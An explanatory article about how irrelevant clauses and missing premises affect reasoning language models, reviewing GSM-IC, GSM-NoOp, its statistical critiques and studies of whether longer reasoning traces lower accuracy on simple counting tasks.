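# How irrelevant details and missing premises affect language models that reason at length

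## What are a distractor, a missing premise and extended reasoning?

A distractor is text in a question that has no bearing on the correct answer. A missing premise is a fact that the question omits but needs in order to have a unique answer. Researchers introduce these defects into test questions for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to test how well a model distinguishes what a question depends on from what it doesn't. Much of this work concerns reasoning models, which write out extended reasoning before they answer. A distractor can cause such a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise get right. When a premise is missing, the model can keep reasoning for thousands of tokens (the small units of text that models process) and often still gives a definite answer.

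People use "extended reasoning" to mean at least three different things, which makes it hard to answer the separate question of whether it causes models' errors on problems with distractors or missing premises.

### How models came to reason at length

OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token in English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A trace of 4,000 tokens would therefore be about 3,000 words long. The model produces these tokens one at a time, and each depends on the question and everything the model has already written.

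Writing out the steps of a solution can help a language model answer correctly. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before each question, and the models then wrote out their own steps, called a chain of thought. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, more than doubled for the largest models, though the gain was tiny or negative on problems that needed only one step. Wei and colleagues also tested having models write a row of dots in place of the steps, or write the steps only after the answer. Neither worked much better than writing no steps at all, so the benefit seems to have come from the content of the steps and from writing them before the answer. Presumably this dependence on earlier steps can also do harm, because later steps can build on an early one that uses an irrelevant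 number.

Reasoning models write such steps without any worked examples, because they are trained to answer that way. OpenAI released an early one, o1, in September 2024, and the company's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that its performance kept improving with more training and with more time spent on each answer. Reasoning models are usually trained with reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely.

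*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) documents one case in detail, that of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company rewarded the model only for correct final answers and for following a set format, and did not prescribe how it should reason. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, and it rechecked its work and tried alternatives more often.

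If every training problem has an answer, this kind of reward scheme never rewards a model for declining to answer. Li and Gu (2026) argue in *AbstentionOPSD* that such training biases models towards giving an answer, whatever the question. These models are usually compared with instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to produce long reasoning traces.

Users can partly control how long a trace runs. OpenAI gives developers an effort setting with up to seven levels, from none to max, and says the reasoning can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. Older Claude models take a token budget instead. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes that budget as a target, since the model may stop well short of it, and Anthropic's newer models use effort levels instead. Experimenters can therefore request more reasoning, but they have to count the tokens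 afterwards to learn whether they got it.

### The usual benefit, and its exceptions

More reasoning usually means more correct answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from September 2026, has a numeric effort setting, and raising it from 25 to 100 increases the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. The output also becomes about two and a half times as long, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models; on the 2026 AIME, an answer grows from 4,600 tokens to 11,400. *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems whose state keeps changing, also found gains from higher effort, though they shrank at the highest settings. In that test, longer traces were more likely to be correct even when question difficulty was held constant.

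The rule has exceptions on ordinary tasks. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that maximum effort lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of graduate-level science questions, and that of GPT-5.2 on a programming benchmark. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) shows that when the model of the same name works as a coding agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools, its output grows with every increase in effort, while its success rate rises overall but with plateaus and dips. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) cites a public leaderboard for agents on which higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. So when accuracy falls with effort on a question that contains a distractor, the distractor may not be the cause, and finding out requires testing the same question without it.

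Overthinking is reasoning that goes on far longer than a question needs. Guo and colleagues concede that DeepSeek-R1 overthinks simpler questions. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions reasoning models that use hundreds of tokens to add 2 and 3. This wastes time and money, but the answer may still be correct.

Inverse scaling is a more serious problem, in which accuracy falls as the reasoning trace gets longer. The term is older than reasoning models and originally referred mostly to tasks on which bigger models did worse than small ones. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied it to the length of reasoning in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, and they had to build new tasks to find much of it. On standard sets of arithmetic problems, including one with irrelevant sentences mixed in, accuracy stayed high as the traces grew. The older tasks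 on which bigger models did worse also showed hardly any decline with longer reasoning. Any harm from long reasoning is therefore limited to a minority of questions.

### One phone call, three ways

Take a call from a payphone. The call lasts 36 minutes. The first 16 minutes cost 50 cents each, and after that the price drops to 20 cents a minute. How much does the call cost? The first stretch comes to 16 × 0.50 = 8 dollars and the remaining 20 minutes to 20 × 0.20 = 4 dollars, so the answer is 12 dollars. (Li and Gu use this problem with a first rate of 25 cents, at which both stretches happen to cost 4 dollars. Doubling the rate keeps them apart.)

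The problem could also say that the caller spent five of the minutes on hold. The answer is still 12 dollars, because a payphone charges for time on the line whether or not anyone is talking, but a hasty reader might subtract the five minutes. This kind of distractor is called a no-op clause, after the programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. It looks relevant to a word problem but doesn't change the solution. Distractors can also be much longer. A paragraph on a rival phone company's rates would be a hard negative, which is a distractor written to resemble the question closely without helping to answer it.

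The third version is the original question with the first rate deleted. The remaining facts are that the call lasts 36 minutes and that the price drops to 20 cents per minute after 16 minutes. If r is the missing rate in dollars per minute, the cost is 16r + 4. Since the price drops, r must be more than 0.20, so we can conclude only that the call costs more than 7.20 dollars. The question is now ill-posed, meaning that its stated premises do not determine exactly one answer. A good reply is to point out that the first rate is missing and ask for it.

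Such a reply is an abstention. The literature uses the word broadly. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, defines it as refusing to answer and includes refusals on safety grounds. For a missing premise, it is more useful to define it narrowly as declining to give a definite answer, by saying what is missing or asking for it. Some replies are still borderline. A model might reply that the first rate is missing but that at 50 cents a minute the call would cost 12 dollars, which is close to what the survey calls partial abstention. Or it might reply only "16r + 4 dollars". That is correct algebra, but under the grading instructions that Li and Gu reproduce for Fan and colleagues' questions, a formula with variables counts as an unsupported answer. To pass, the reply has to state that the information is insufficient.

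Fan and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let P be a set of premises and Q a question, and let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to Q that follow logically from P. Remove one premise and call the remaining set P′. The result is a missing premise problem if and only if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1,

where the bars stand for the number of answers in the set. With all its premises, the payphone problem has one answer in the set, 12 dollars. Without the first rate no definite amount follows, and the set is empty. In fact this is the only way the number can change, since taking a premise away never lets more conclusions follow. Someone might prefer to count the answers that are compatible with the premises, in which case the third version has infinitely many of them, every amount above 7.20 dollars. The condition "not one" holds on either count.

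A distractor, by contrast, can be removed without changing the set of answers. If D is the clause about being on hold, then F(P with D, Q) = F(P, Q). Not everything that can be removed this way is a distractor, since a sentence that repeats the length of the call can also go without changing F, but it is still relevant. The model should answer the version with the clause about being on hold, because that question has an answer. Declining it would be false abstention, which means abstaining on a question that can be answered. The model should decline only when the first rate is missing, because then the question has no answer. A model that became more cautious about everything might therefore improve on missing premises while doing worse on distractors.

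### Three claims about length

Papers and press accounts often suggest that extended reasoning amplifies these failures. That can mean any of the following:

- **(a)** The same model does worse when it reasons longer.
- **(b)** Reasoning models do worse than instruction-tuned models.
- **(c)** The defect in the question makes the reasoning trace longer.

To test claim (a), an experimenter keeps the model and the questions fixed while the length of the reasoning varies. In a controlled-length test, the experimenter sets or requests how much the model reasons. In a natural-length test, the experimenter leaves the length unconstrained and sorts the model's answers by length. Suppose one model gets the payphone question with the irrelevant clause a hundred times at low effort and a hundred times at high effort, and answers 12 dollars 95 times at low effort and 80 times at high effort. That would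 be evidence for (a). To check whether the clause caused the drop, the experimenter would also run the question without the clause at both settings. If accuracy fell just as far, the clause would not have caused the drop.

Testing claim (b) requires comparing models on the same questions, preferably models that differ in their reasoning training and in little else. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that often call for abstention, and found that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. The drop could come from the training itself or from the longer output, since reasoning models differ from others in both, as Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* points out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet,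 and switching on extended thinking multiplies its output by a further 10 to 20. If the training is the cause, shortening the trace might not help at all. Li and Gu's point about rewards would predict a bias towards answering even in a model limited to a short trace.

To test claim (c), the experimenter gives one model an intact question and a defective version of it, then compares the token counts. Fan and colleagues did this with pairs of mathematics problems, one complete and one with a premise removed. They distinguish the effect from ordinary overthinking, where some models write more than others on the same intact question. Claim (c) concerns only the number of tokens that the defect adds, not accuracy. For example, a model given the payphone question without its first rate might invent the same rate after two sentences or after writing three times as much as it would for the intact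 question.

The effect described in claim (c) can also produce false evidence for claim (a). Suppose a test mixes intact and defective questions, then compares accuracy on long and short traces. If missing premises cause both longer traces and more wrong answers, the long traces will contain more errors even if length has no effect on accuracy. Intact but hard questions create the same problem, because models reason longer on them and get more of them wrong. Comparing long and short traces on the same question removes both problems.

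## What did the irrelevant clauses of GSM-NoOp show?

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) reported that every language model they tested did much worse on school math problems when they added an irrelevant, or "no-op", clause. They called the altered problems GSM-NoOp. People still cite the result as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. An earlier test had found a similar weakness in older models.

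### An earlier test with irrelevant sentences

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 fairly easy problems from GSM8K and made many versions of each, adding a different irrelevant sentence to each version. They called the set GSM-IC, for irrelevant context.

An irrelevant detail can cause an error even when its number never enters the calculation. In one problem, Maria buys soap at 8 dollars a bar, and each bar lasts two months. She needs six bars a year, so a year's soap costs 48 dollars. An added sentence says that her neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. Shi and colleagues tried several ways of prompting a model to write out its steps. With one of them, the model treated 10 months as the time between Maria's own purchases and answered 960 dollars. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, it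 did no arithmetic with the 10, but it failed to account for how long a bar lasts and answered 96 dollars.

OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the main model in the study, solved 95% of the original problems with chain-of-thought prompting and 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence. Shi and colleagues also found that it solved every version of only 6% of the problems. This measure is strict because they tested about 40 versions of each problem. A model with an independent 99% chance of solving each version would solve every version of only two thirds of the problems.

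Accuracy was 63.1% when the irrelevant sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was about something else, such as a person's shoe size. *DIMSUM* (2025), a paper on how the parts of a word problem relate to each other, objects that mentioning the shoe size of somebody's brother makes the text awkward or even incoherent. The complaint about realism is fair, but the off-topic sentences did less harm, so leaving them out would have made the average drop larger. They still lowered the model's accuracy by about 14 points, even though few readers would think them relevant to the problem.

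Some simple measures helped. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when Shi and colleagues told the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information", to 76.8% when they gave it a worked example that contained a distractor, and to 88.1% when they took the most common answer from 20 attempts. With the last method, the model wrote far more text in total, but as 20 separate solutions rather than one long one. Gema and colleagues later found no inverse scaling in reasoning models on GSM-IC.

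### How Apple built GSM-NoOp

GSM8K is public, so models may have been trained on its questions and answers. To get around this, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of its test questions into templates with variables for the names and numbers. Each number has a range, and each template has conditions that keep the answer sensible, for example that it must be a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each question to make GSM-Symbolic, a set of 5,000 questions.

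The payphone problem is one of these templates. In one version, a call costs 60 cents a minute for the first 10 minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 6 + 25 = 31 dollars. Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problem harder by adding clauses that change the answer. First they lowered the price to 30 cents a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the cost to 24 dollars. Then they added a 25% discount on bills above 10 dollars, which reduces it to 18 dollars.

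Problems in GSM-NoOp include an added clause that doesn't affect the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has. Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

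Another OpenAI model, o1-preview, made a similar mistake with a shopping problem. Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and some paper for $19, which comes to $291. The question says that prices were 10% lower last year and asks what Liam should pay now. The model subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

### How far the scores fell

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models. They asked each to solve the problems step by step and put eight solved GSM8K problems in the prompt as examples. The table gives the percent accuracy of seven of them, and the last column gives the difference in percentage points between GSM8K and GSM-NoOp.

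| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | Two clauses that matter | One no-op clause (GSM-NoOp) | Drop from GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 | 65.7 |
| Gemma2-27B | 89.7 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 | 59.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 76.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.2 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 | 32.1 |
| o1-mini | 95.1 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 | 29.1 |
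| o1-preview | 94.9 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 17.5 |

Futurism's *Fake It Till You Make It* reported that accuracy dropped by 17.5 to 65.7 percent, but these figures are percentage points, so the relative losses were larger. Phi-3-mini, for example, lost 78% of its correct answers. Some weak models that the table leaves out lost fewer points than o1-preview because their scores were already low. The smallest Gemma model fell from 12.1% to 4.7%.

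The extra length of the question can't explain the drop, at least for the best models. Adding two relevant clauses did not lower o1-preview's score, but adding one irrelevant clause lowered it by 15 points compared with GSM-Symbolic. GPT-4o's score fell 7 points with the two relevant clauses and 32 with the irrelevant one.

Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried to help the models by changing the eight examples in the prompt. In a test called NoOp-Symb, all eight were versions of the question the model was about to get, with different numbers and without the no-op clause. The prompt therefore contained the correct steps eight times, and the model only had to repeat them. In another test, NoOp-NoOp, the examples were eight different questions that contained no-op clauses, with solutions that ignored them.

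Accuracy did not return to normal in either test. With NoOp-Symb, the stronger models' scores barely changed, but some weaker models improved a lot, which Mirzadeh and colleagues point out but do not explain. With NoOp-NoOp, Llama3-8B did no better than before and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This conflicts with the GSM-IC results, in which an example with a distractor helped a little.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that neither worked examples nor fine-tuning, which means further training on a particular kind of question, would easily solve the problem. The evidence on fine-tuning is thin because they ran only one such experiment, in which they trained a model on questions with one added relevant clause and tested it on questions with two. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, did train models on problems with strong distractors,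 and the models became more accurate, even on problems unlike those in the training set.

### Did reasoning models do worse?

Mirzadeh and colleagues never varied how long a model reasoned, so GSM-NoOp provides no evidence on claim (a), that the same model does worse when it reasons longer. It still often comes up in discussions of whether long reasoning does harm.

The results are evidence against claim (b), that reasoning models do worse than instruction-tuned ones. The only reasoning models in the study, o1-preview and o1-mini, had the highest scores on GSM-NoOp. They also lost the smallest shares of their correct answers, 18% for o1-preview and 31% for o1-mini. GPT-4o lost 34%, GPT-4o-mini lost 43%, and each of the 21 other models lost more than half.

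I wouldn't make much of the small gap between o1-mini and GPT-4o.

The 2.9-point gap between them is smaller than the typical variation between batches of 100 questions. The lead of o1-preview is much larger, but Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that better training data may have helped, as well as reasoning training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models worse on questions that call for abstention, so claim (b) may hold for missing premises but not for distractors.

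### The statistical objections

*GSM-Symbolic* also claims, more broadly, that models do worse when only the names and numbers in a question change. Most of the statistical criticism concerns this claim.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the models, all with downloadable weights, on the original 100 questions and their 5,000 variants. Their analysis did not treat the 50 variants of a question as independent. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder, and controlling for this removed the effect in 4 of the 8.

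Długosz and colleagues left the no-op questions out of their study, so their criticism applies to the broader claim but not to the drop on GSM-NoOp. Larger numbers are unlikely to explain that drop, because Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-NoOp from the GSM-Symbolic templates, and GPT-4o scored 94.9% on GSM-Symbolic but 63.1% on GSM-NoOp.

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov reached a similar conclusion from the published scores. They found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-Symbolic than on the original questions, and one did significantly better. But every model did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp.

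In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the differences on GSM-Symbolic are not significant under their critics' assumptions. But they reject those assumptions, which treat each answer as a toss of a weighted coin. They argue that someone who truly understands a question should get it right every time when only the names change. The no-op result doesn't depend on which side is right.

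### Pattern matching, or a fair reading of the question?

The drop on GSM-NoOp is real, but its cause is disputed. Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute it to pattern matching. In their view, a model matches a problem to similar ones in its training data and imitates their solutions, without working out what the statements mean. Those training problems mostly contain only facts that the solution needs, so the model learns to turn every statement into an operation. It subtracts the small kiwis, and it tends to multiply when a problem contains the word "discount", whatever the context.

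Mehrdad Farajtabar, who led the work, went further, saying the team had found "no evidence of formal reasoning" in language models, according to The Decoder's *Apple AI researchers question OpenAI's claims about o1's reasoning capabilities*. The AI researcher François Chollet agreed, calling the study "one more piece of evidence to add to the pile". But a model that turned every statement into an operation would get nearly all of GSM-NoOp wrong, and o1-preview got 77% of it right. At most, the scores show a tendency to do this, which is stronger in some models than in others.

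Another, more charitable explanation is that people usually mention things because they matter, so a reader may fairly assume that a stated detail should count. *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), a blog post named after Paul Grice, the philosopher of conversation, argues that if somebody asks how many kiwis Oliver has and mentions that five are small, perhaps only normal-sized kiwis count. When the blogger told ChatGPT that the question came from a test that might include misleading details, it answered 190. This is weak evidence because it comes from one question put to one model.

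Both explanations predict the answer 185, but they make different predictions about clauses that no sensible reader would take into account. If the models are reading the question charitably, they should ignore such clauses, but if they turn statements into operations, they should still make mistakes.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of this kind that used new questions because Apple never released the GSM-NoOp ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a no-op clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One that passed described a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a question about a smaller purchase. In one that failed, a player's three baskets later turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could well change the total.

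On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost the same drop that Apple had reported. On the 117 questions with truly irrelevant clauses, the drop was between 0 and 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Progress since Apple published its results can't explain why the drop disappeared for GPT-4o, because the version tested was from August 2024 and already existed at the time.

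One weakness of the test is that language models did the sorting, and they may call a clause ambiguous for the same reason that other models act on it. In that case the filter would have removed hard questions along with unclear ones. Claude Opus also sorted the clauses and often disagreed with GPT-5.5, passing 36% of them instead of 12%, though the drop was indistinguishable from zero on its selection too. Another weakness is the sample size. With 117 questions, the margin of error on a score of 95% is about 4 points either way, which is small enough to rule out a drop of 30 points but not one of 3.

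Some of Apple's examples are more ambiguous than others. One asks how much more 10 loaves of sourdough cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The difference is 60 dollars if every item is counted. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered 39, which is understandable given the word "if". o1-preview's answer to the question about Liam is harder to defend, because that question asks what he should pay now.

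A charitable reading doesn't explain everything either. In the NoOp-NoOp test, eight solved examples showed the models that they should ignore such clauses, yet Llama3-8B and Phi-3 did no better. The shoe sizes in GSM-IC also lowered accuracy, though nobody would expect them to matter. It seems that older and smaller models were distractible, while most of GPT-4o's measured drop came from ambiguous questions. The failure of the solved examples is also a problem for the pattern-matching explanation. The ICLR Blogposts analysis points out that it might mean the models are bad at matching patterns in their prompts, since a good pattern matcher could have copied the steps.

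### Newer models and people

Because Apple kept the questions private, outside researchers can't run newer models on the original GSM-NoOp, and no one has published scores on it for models from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitutes are new sets of the same type, including the one in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* and *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of Bangla word problems for grades 6 to 8, some with one to four irrelevant details added. *BanglaMATH* reports that neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor DeepSeek V3 was strongly robust to these details and that both often used them in their solutions.

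GSM-NoOp has no human baseline either. Farajtabar asked whether a schoolchild's score would change by about 10% if only the names in a test changed, but the team tested no schoolchildren. Shi and colleagues cite psychology studies in which irrelevant information made children, and even some adults, less accurate at solving problems. Giving the no-op questions to people would also help settle the argument about ambiguity. If many people also answered 185, it would be hard to call that answer a failure specific to language models.

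## Does longer reasoning make models fail at simple counting?

Gema and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning makes models more distractible, using questions far easier than those in GSM-NoOp. A typical question mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant percentages and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all of these questions correctly without reasoning, but only 85–90% when it reasoned at length.

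This result bears directly on claim (a), that the same model does worse when it reasons longer. But Gema's team measured the effect of length in two ways, which gave conflicting results for several models.

### Counting to two

Each question starts with two things, such as an apple and an orange, followed by one to five distractors. The last sentence asks for the total, such as how many fruits you have, and the answer is always 2.

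In a set called Misleading Math, the distractors are statements containing numbers. In the example that Gema and colleagues use to introduce the task, a friend offers a riddle that gives a 61% chance that the fruits are a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange. In the other set, Misleading Python, the friend runs a snippet of Python code and says it has something to do with the fruits. One snippet divides the factorial of 3, which is 6, by the greatest common divisor of 8 and 12, which is 4, and rounds down to 1. This result is unrelated to how many fruits you have.

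Each set contains 2,500 questions, 500 for each number of distractors. The counting never gets harder, so a drop in accuracy can't come from the arithmetic.

### Two ways to compare short and long reasoning

Gema and colleagues tested nine reasoning models. Three were Anthropic's (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4) and three were OpenAI's (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3). The other three, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, have downloadable weights.

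In the controlled-length test, Gema's team set a reasoning budget in advance, such as 1,024 or 16,384 tokens. In the prompt, they stated the budget, told the model in capital letters that it must use all of it, and included a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink". OpenAI's models don't accept a number, so their budget was low, medium or high effort. To get answers without any reasoning, the team turned reasoning off in the Claude models and gave the downloadable models an empty reasoning trace to continue from. OpenAI's models have no such option. Each model answered the questions three times at each budget, and the team averaged the accuracy and number of tokens for each budget. All the models wrote more when the budget was larger, though not in proportion to it, and DeepSeek R1 wrote far more than the others in response to the same prompt.

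The natural-length test has no budget, and the prompt only tells the model to work through the problem step by step. The researchers collected five answers to each question and ranked them by the length of the reasoning trace. They grouped the shortest traces from every question, then the second shortest, and so on, and compared the accuracy of the five groups. Each group has one trace from every question, so hard questions can't be overrepresented among the long traces.

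In a milder version of the controlled-length test, called cautioned overthinking, the prompt gives a budget between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens but adds that the model doesn't need to use all of it.

### Results for nine models

The table shows how accuracy changed as traces got longer. "No clear change" covers results that stayed flat and results too noisy to show a direction.

| Model | Numbers, controlled length | Numbers, natural length | Code, controlled length | Code, natural length |
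|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | falls | falls | falls | no clear change |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | falls | falls | falls | falls |
| Claude Opus 4 | falls | falls | falls | falls |
| o3-mini | no clear change | no clear change | rises | no clear change |
| o4-mini | rises | falls | rises | no clear change |
| o3 | no clear change | no clear change | rises | no clear change |
| Qwen3-32B | rises | falls | no clear change | no clear change |
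| QwQ-32B | rises | falls | no clear change | no clear change |
| DeepSeek R1 | no clear change | falls | no clear change | no clear change |

Gema and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes most models less accurate on these counting tasks, particularly at natural length. That is true of only one of the four columns. With numerical distractors at natural length, seven of the nine models got worse. In each of the other columns, only Claude models did. (The paper's text also describes a decline for Qwen3-32B with code at controlled length, but its summary table counts that result as noise.)

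The size of the drop also varied a lot. With numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both tests. With code, it fell to about 80% at controlled length and by less at natural length. DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop, at natural length. When a question contained five numerical distractors, its shortest traces were right 70% of the time and its longest only 30%. It had no similar drop at controlled length. The researchers ran a version of R1 compressed to four bits per weight, so the full model might have done better.

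OpenAI's o3 was mostly stable. With numerical distractors, even its longest traces were right more than 92% of the time, and with code distractors, its accuracy rose with effort. This stability may be because o3 wrote shorter traces than Opus 4 or R1. With code distractors, however, OpenAI's models were less accurate than Opus 4, even after Opus 4's accuracy had declined.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got worse with a single numerical distractor, while the two Claude 4 models got worse only with several. Adding distractors made the Claude models' reasoning traces longer and their drops in accuracy larger. The counting was equally easy throughout, so the longer traces support claim (c), that a defect in the question lengthens the reasoning.

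### From 2 games to 26

One of Opus 4's wrong answers shows how this can happen. In the question, you have a board game and a video game. There is a 13% chance that they are imported and a 61% chance that they came from a friend and from that friend's friend. The friend thinks that you probably have no more than 38 games in total and that the number is probably even. Without reasoning, Opus 4 answered 2 and pointed out that 2 is even and well below 38. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it answered 26.

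The long trace contains the right answer twice. Early on, Opus 4 wrote that it was overcomplicating the problem and that the total could be 2. Then it returned to the percentages, which "might be hinting at something more complex". It looked for an even number below 38 and found 13 × 2 = 26. Later it returned to the plain reading but dropped it again, partly because the question said "Calculate".

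Gema and colleagues found that in many traces from both tests, the model gets distracted, considers the simple answer and then goes back to the distractors. They also say that models try to use every piece of information in the prompt, which is often useful. Zhou, Ling and colleagues also report in *When More Thinking Hurts* that models tend to abandon correct answers when they reason for longer.

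The question is arguably misleading. A friend would hardly tell someone with two games that they probably don't have more than 38, so a reader might conclude that the first sentence lists only some of the games. That would justify an answer like "at least two", but not multiplying a percentage by 2.

### Why sorting by length can mislead

The natural-length test compares traces that the model produced under identical conditions, so whatever made some traces longer may also have made them wrong.

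As an invented example, suppose a model tries to use the distractor in one in five of its traces. These traces are long because the model tries out different calculations, and half of them end in a wrong answer. All the other traces are short and correct. Suppose also that length itself causes no errors, and traces go wrong only because of what the model does with the distractor. The model is then right 90% of the time.

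Now take five traces and sort them by length. The chance that none of the five took up the distractor is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In the remaining 67% of cases, the longest trace is a distracted one, and half of those are wrong. So the longest trace is right about 66% of the time:

1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 0.66

The shortest trace is distracted only if all five are, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so the shortest trace is almost always right. Accuracy would fall from nearly 100% to 66% as the traces got longer, even though length caused none of the errors.

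Different numbers reproduce DeepSeek R1's results with five distractors. If 84% of its traces took up a distractor and 70% of those ended in a wrong answer, the shortest of five traces would be right 71% of the time and the longest 30%. The sorted results can't rule out that R1 worked this way, though the match doesn't prove it. Comparing traces on the same question doesn't control for differences between attempts.

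Other studies suggest that long traces are often a sign of trouble. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divides models' answers to a set of math problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek R1 was right 93% of the time in its best groups, where the answers were fairly short, and 44% in the longest group. The paper interprets an unusually long trace as a sign that R1 is struggling. For QwQ and Qwen3, accuracy was about the same at every length. But the groups mix easy and hard problems, which could explain some of R1's decline.

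Trace length also varies with the type of mistake. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) sorts 8,230 answers to questions about images by what went wrong. Traces were about as long as correct ones when the model misread the image or lacked some knowledge, but much longer when its reasoning failed, which usually happened late in the trace. Using a distractor is a reasoning failure, so we should expect it to occur in long traces even if length does no harm.

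*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that, across ten reasoning models, shorter traces on the same question were more often right. The paper suggests that length matters mainly because it reflects failed branches, which are approaches the model tries and abandons. Removing a failed branch from an incorrect trace made the model substantially more likely to reach the right answer, apparently because the abandoned attempt had influenced later steps. The experiments used math and science questions without planted distractors, but the finding fits the trace about the games, where later steps could build on the number 26 once Opus 4 had written it down. If so, longer reasoning might do harm indirectly, by giving the model more chances to make a mistake that it can't fully undo.

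### What the controlled-length test adds

In the controlled-length test, the experimenter sets the budget before the model starts writing, so going wrong can't put a trace in the high-budget group. If the invented model above behaved the same way at every budget, it would score 90% at all of them, even though its accuracy would fall steeply when its traces were sorted by length.

The three models with downloadable weights come close to this. With numerical distractors, all three got worse at natural length, but none did at controlled length. Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B even improved when they went from no reasoning to a little, then leveled off. For these models, sorting probably explains most of the natural-length result.

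Gema and colleagues also tested the nine models on 200 zebra puzzles, logic puzzles that describe a row of people through dozens of clues and ask, for example, where the fan of a certain football team stands. All but the largest puzzles included distracting clues. When the models chose how long to reason, every model's accuracy fell as its traces got longer. But o3-mini and the three Claude models did better overall when the prompt set a larger reasoning budget, though the accuracy of the two Claude 4 models dipped at intermediate budgets. The other five models showed no clear trend with budget.

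Gema's team suggest that a stated budget may keep a model from exploring needlessly. In the longest natural traces, they found models trying every possible arrangement and repeatedly doubting their own deductions. But a model stuck on a puzzle would write the same kind of trace, so being stuck may have caused both the length and the error.

On the counting questions, the Claude models' accuracy fell as the reasoning budget rose, with both kinds of distractor. Sorting can't explain this, because asking the models for more reasoning did cause more errors. If half of Opus 4's distracted traces were wrong, as in the invented example, its fall to 85–90% would mean that a large budget raised the share of distracted traces from almost none to between 20% and 30%.

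Still, the request changes more than the length of the trace. An instruction in capital letters to spend 16,384 tokens on counting two fruits might lead a model to treat the question as a trick and focus on the percentages. The prompt would then direct the model to the distractors, and the longer trace would be a side effect. The keywords add to this problem because they also change with the budget. The prompt also included an instruction to choose from "the provided options", although the counting questions have none. That instruction was the same at every budget above zero, so it can't explain a decline between those budgets. But it was missing from the prompt for answers without reasoning, so it could affect comparisons with those answers.

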